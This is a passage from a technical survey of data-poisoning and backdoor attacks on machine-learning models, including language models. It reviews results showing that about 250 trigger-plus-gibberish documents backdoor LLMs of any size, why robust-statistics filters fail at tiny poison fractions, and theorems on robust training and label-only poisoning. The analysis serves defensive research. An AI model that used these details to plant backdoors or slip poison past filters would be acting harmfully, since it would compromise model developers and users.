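The lower bounds also don't show that an attacker could construct such a poison. They let the adversary place points anywhere in the space, but a real attacker chooses images or text, which a network trained partly on the poison turns into features. Tran and colleagues regard this as a barrier to undetectable attacks. But real features can have heavier tails than a Gaussian, which makes poison harder to detect.

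Another difference is that evaluations often give the filter the true poisoning rate. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026), a study of attacks on spiking neural networks, uses the test pool's true rate to set how many examples the filter removes. One pool contains 592 poisoned examples and 3,000 clean ones, a rate of 16.5%, although the attack poisoned only 10% of the class. The defender benefits both from knowing the rate and from the rate being higher.

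The theory assumes an adversary who knows the filter and responds to it, but many tests use attacks designed without considering the filter. The medical-imaging study, for example, leaves out poisons optimised to evade detection. SEVER's theory allows the adversary to remove clean points as well as add bad ones, but its experiments only add bad points. Good results in such tests are therefore weak evidence of how a filter would perform against an attacker who has studied it.

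### When ε is a few parts in a million

All these guarantees depend on ε, the corrupted fraction. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that for backdoors in language models, the number of poisoned documents matters much more than the fraction.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and used proportionally more text for the larger models. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then random tokens, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 such documents but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

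The same pattern appeared when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. They did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic safety training. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

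*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) had proved something similar for simpler models. If the clean data lie in a subspace and the trigger moves inputs out of it, a linear classifier can learn to respond to the trigger without changing its answer on any clean example. More clean data therefore do not counteract the poison. The number of poisoned examples that the theorem requires depends on the complexity of the model class and the desired success rate, but not on the amount of clean data. Because this number grows with complexity, the theorem would not predict one as low as 250 for a model with billions of parameters.

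The guarantees of robust statistics are very strong at ε = 0.0000016, the fraction for the largest model. Ignoring constants, the spectral filter would estimate a Gaussian mean to within about six millionths of a standard deviation. But these guarantees are nearly irrelevant to backdoors, because a backdoor does not need to move the mean. It changes the model's behaviour on inputs that almost never occur in clean data, so they barely affect an average over it.

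The condition for spectral signatures is very demanding at such a small ε. At 5% poison, the poison's mean must be about 11σ from the clean mean, but at 0.00016% it must be about 1,900σ away. In 4,096 dimensions, clean points typically lie at most 64σ from their mean, so checking each point's length would be enough to find poison that far out. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the filter may catch subtler poison in practice, though its theory gives no reason to expect this.

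The lower bounds also become less relevant. In the earlier covariance example, 5% poison made a variance of 0.2 look like 1. To do the same with a fraction of 0.0000016, the adversary would have to place the poison about 700 standard deviations from the mean. With d = 10,000, clean points have length about 100, so the poison would be obvious. An adversary with so few points can't secretly make a large change to a statistic such as a variance, which the hidden-direction constructions require.

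A useful guarantee against backdoors would limit the number of poisoned examples that survive the filter. If an attacker inserts 2,500 documents and a filter removes 90% of them, 250 remain, which may be enough for the attack to work. Le and colleagues found that the share of poison removed, which researchers often use to compare filters, correlated only weakly with whether the attack still worked. The purity of the remaining data was a much better predictor, but in one test the trigger still worked every time even though the filtered data were over 99.9% clean.

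### Training as a test

Training a model and measuring its performance both take polynomial time, so they count as fast computations in the sense used here. If poisoned data are computationally indistinguishable from some possible clean dataset, models trained on the two must therefore score about the same on anything the defender can measure. If models trained on the poisoned data scored five points lower on a benchmark, for example, training a model and running the benchmark would be a fast test that tells the datasets apart. The model trained on poisoned data can still be wrong, as with the hidden shift of a mean, but the defender can't discover this from the dataset alone.

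The argument covers only behaviour that the defender knows how to elicit. An attacker can check a backdoor in seconds by typing the trigger, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't run that test. The models that Souly and colleagues poisoned wrote coherent text without the trigger, so an ordinary evaluation would not have exposed the backdoor. The poisoned documents in that study would probably be easy to find another way, since they all contain the same phrase followed by random tokens. The argument is also limited by cost, because training a large model even once is expensive and detecting a small effect may take many runs.

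Manoj and Blum show that a defender who knows what kinds of trigger are possible, but not which one the attacker used, can use training as a test for poisoning. The defender minimises the robust loss, which counts an example as wrong if any permitted trigger would make the model misclassify it. A poisoned example might be a picture of a 7 with a mark in the corner and the label 0. A classifier that recognises 7s whatever mark they carry must disagree with this label, which raises its loss. With enough data, the defender therefore either obtains a classifier that resists the backdoor or sees a high loss and rejects the dataset.

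The experiment used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Ordinary training had 1% error on the training data with or without poison, and with 5% poison the backdoor worked every time. Training against small changes to the images reduced the backdoor's success rate to at most 1% for up to 20% poison. The robust loss on the training data rose from 0.09 without poison to 0.13 at 5% and 0.27 at 20%. The increase is about as large as the poisoned fraction, so a few hundred poisoned documents among millions would not visibly change the loss.

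### Rules that poisoned labels can install

A defender who finds one trigger phrase can block it. But a backdoor may respond to a rule that many inputs satisfy, such as a writing style, and blocking known triggers then achieves little. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, asks whether an attacker could install a rule that no fast algorithm can reconstruct, much as only the holder of a secret key can produce valid digital signatures. The answer is no if the rule enters training only through labels. The theorem rests on four definitions:

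- A trigger rule V assigns 1 to inputs that should set off the backdoor and 0 to all others.
- Installation succeeds if, on new inputs from a given distribution, the model rarely misses a trigger and rarely fires without one.
- Installation is by poisoning if V affects training only through the labels V(x) of examples from that same distribution. The network's design and the random choices made in training must not depend on V.
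- A backdoor has cryptographic asymmetry if a fast procedure can install V from a polynomial number of examples, but any fast defender who receives polynomially many labelled examples has only a negligible chance of approximating V.

The proof that poisoning can't produce such an asymmetry is short.

1. Suppose a fast training procedure installs V from m labelled examples.
2. A defender with m labelled examples from the same distribution runs the same procedure on them.
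3. To predict V(x) for a new input x, the defender gives x to the resulting model and checks whether the backdoor fires.
4. Because installation succeeds, the prediction is rarely wrong. Its error rate is at most the larger of the model's rates of missed triggers and false alarms.

The attacker's training procedure is therefore a learning algorithm for V, so poisoning can install only rules that a fast algorithm can learn. A defender can learn any installed rule from no more labelled examples than the attacker used. Basing the rule on a secret key doesn't help the attacker, because the key can affect the weights only through the labels.

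Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2. The inputs were lists of 16 integers from 0 to 1023. The rule multiplied each integer by a secret weight, added the products modulo 1024 and fired if the total was at least 512. In the easy version, one secret position had weight 1 and the others had weight 0. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random.

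The attacker fine-tuned each model to output a fixed phrase on triggers. The defender fine-tuned a fresh copy, with the same number of labelled examples, to classify inputs as triggers or non-triggers. The table gives the range of accuracy across the four models on new inputs, where guessing scores 0.5.

| Rule | Number of triggers in training | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 10 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.48–0.54 |
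| One secret position | 100 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.51–0.59 |
| One secret position | 1,000 | 0.68–0.83 | 0.67–0.79 |
| One secret position | 10,000 | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 |
| Random weights | 10 to 10,000 | 0.48–0.52 | 0.48–0.52 |

Under the hard rule, the attacker's models classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly, so they had memorised many of the labels without learning the rule. Reconstructing the random weights is an instance of Learning with Rounding, a close relative of Learning with Errors, but with only 16 weights it is not cryptographically hard. Gradient-based training fails on the rule because different choices of weights give almost uncorrelated labels, the same reason that SQ algorithms fail on parities.

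A second experiment used rules that fire only if the input contains all of k secret strings, for k from 1 to 10. The attacker and the defender needed about the same number of examples to reach 95% accuracy. When the defender had to find likely triggers by searching the poisoned model, it needed the same number of examples for one or two strings and somewhat more for three to eight. With ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. For three published attacks that use sentence structure, writing style or word statistics as triggers, the attacker's average accuracy was 0.79 to 0.90 and the defender's was 0.80 to 0.88.

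The theorem assumes that the attacker's training examples come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor must work. It does not apply to cryptographic constructions, which can hide backdoors by means other than poisoned labels.

The most restrictive assumption is that the defender already has labelled triggers. Knowing which examples contain the trigger would solve the problem of filtering a dataset. A defender with the trained model can check any input by running it, so the hard part is finding an input that activates the backdoor. Half of all inputs did so in the first experiment, but ordinary text almost never contains a secret phrase. The theorem is therefore about reconstructing a rule from examples, and it neither provides a filter nor helps a defender who can't find a trigger.

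### Filtering and robust training

Manoj and Blum prove that, under their assumptions, using a learning method that tolerates the poison is no easier than filtering it out. Backdoor filtering means finding a subset of the training data on which minimising the robust loss gives a classifier that resists all permitted triggers on new data. Robust generalisation means producing such a classifier by any method.

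A defender with a filter can get a robust classifier by training on the examples the filter keeps. To turn a robust learner into a filter, the defender splits the data at random into two halves, trains a classifier on each half and uses it to check the other. A robust classifier gives triggered examples their true labels, so its predictions disagree with the attacker's false labels. Removing every example whose label disagrees with the prediction removes nearly all the poison and few clean examples. The learner must tolerate twice the poisoned fraction that the filter faces, so the two tasks are only nearly equivalent.

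The equivalence concerns how much data the tasks need. It extends to computing time only if the defender can minimise the robust loss efficiently, which is possible for linear classifiers and some natural sets of triggers. In those cases, a mislabelled poison that defeats every fast filter also defeats every fast robust learner. There is no such guarantee for neural networks.

When there are few enough poisoned examples, the filter in the proof returns the whole dataset unchanged. The robust loss is already low in that case, and a classifier that minimises it still resists the backdoor. This protection requires knowing the set of possible triggers in advance, and someone training a language model on web text usually doesn't know it.
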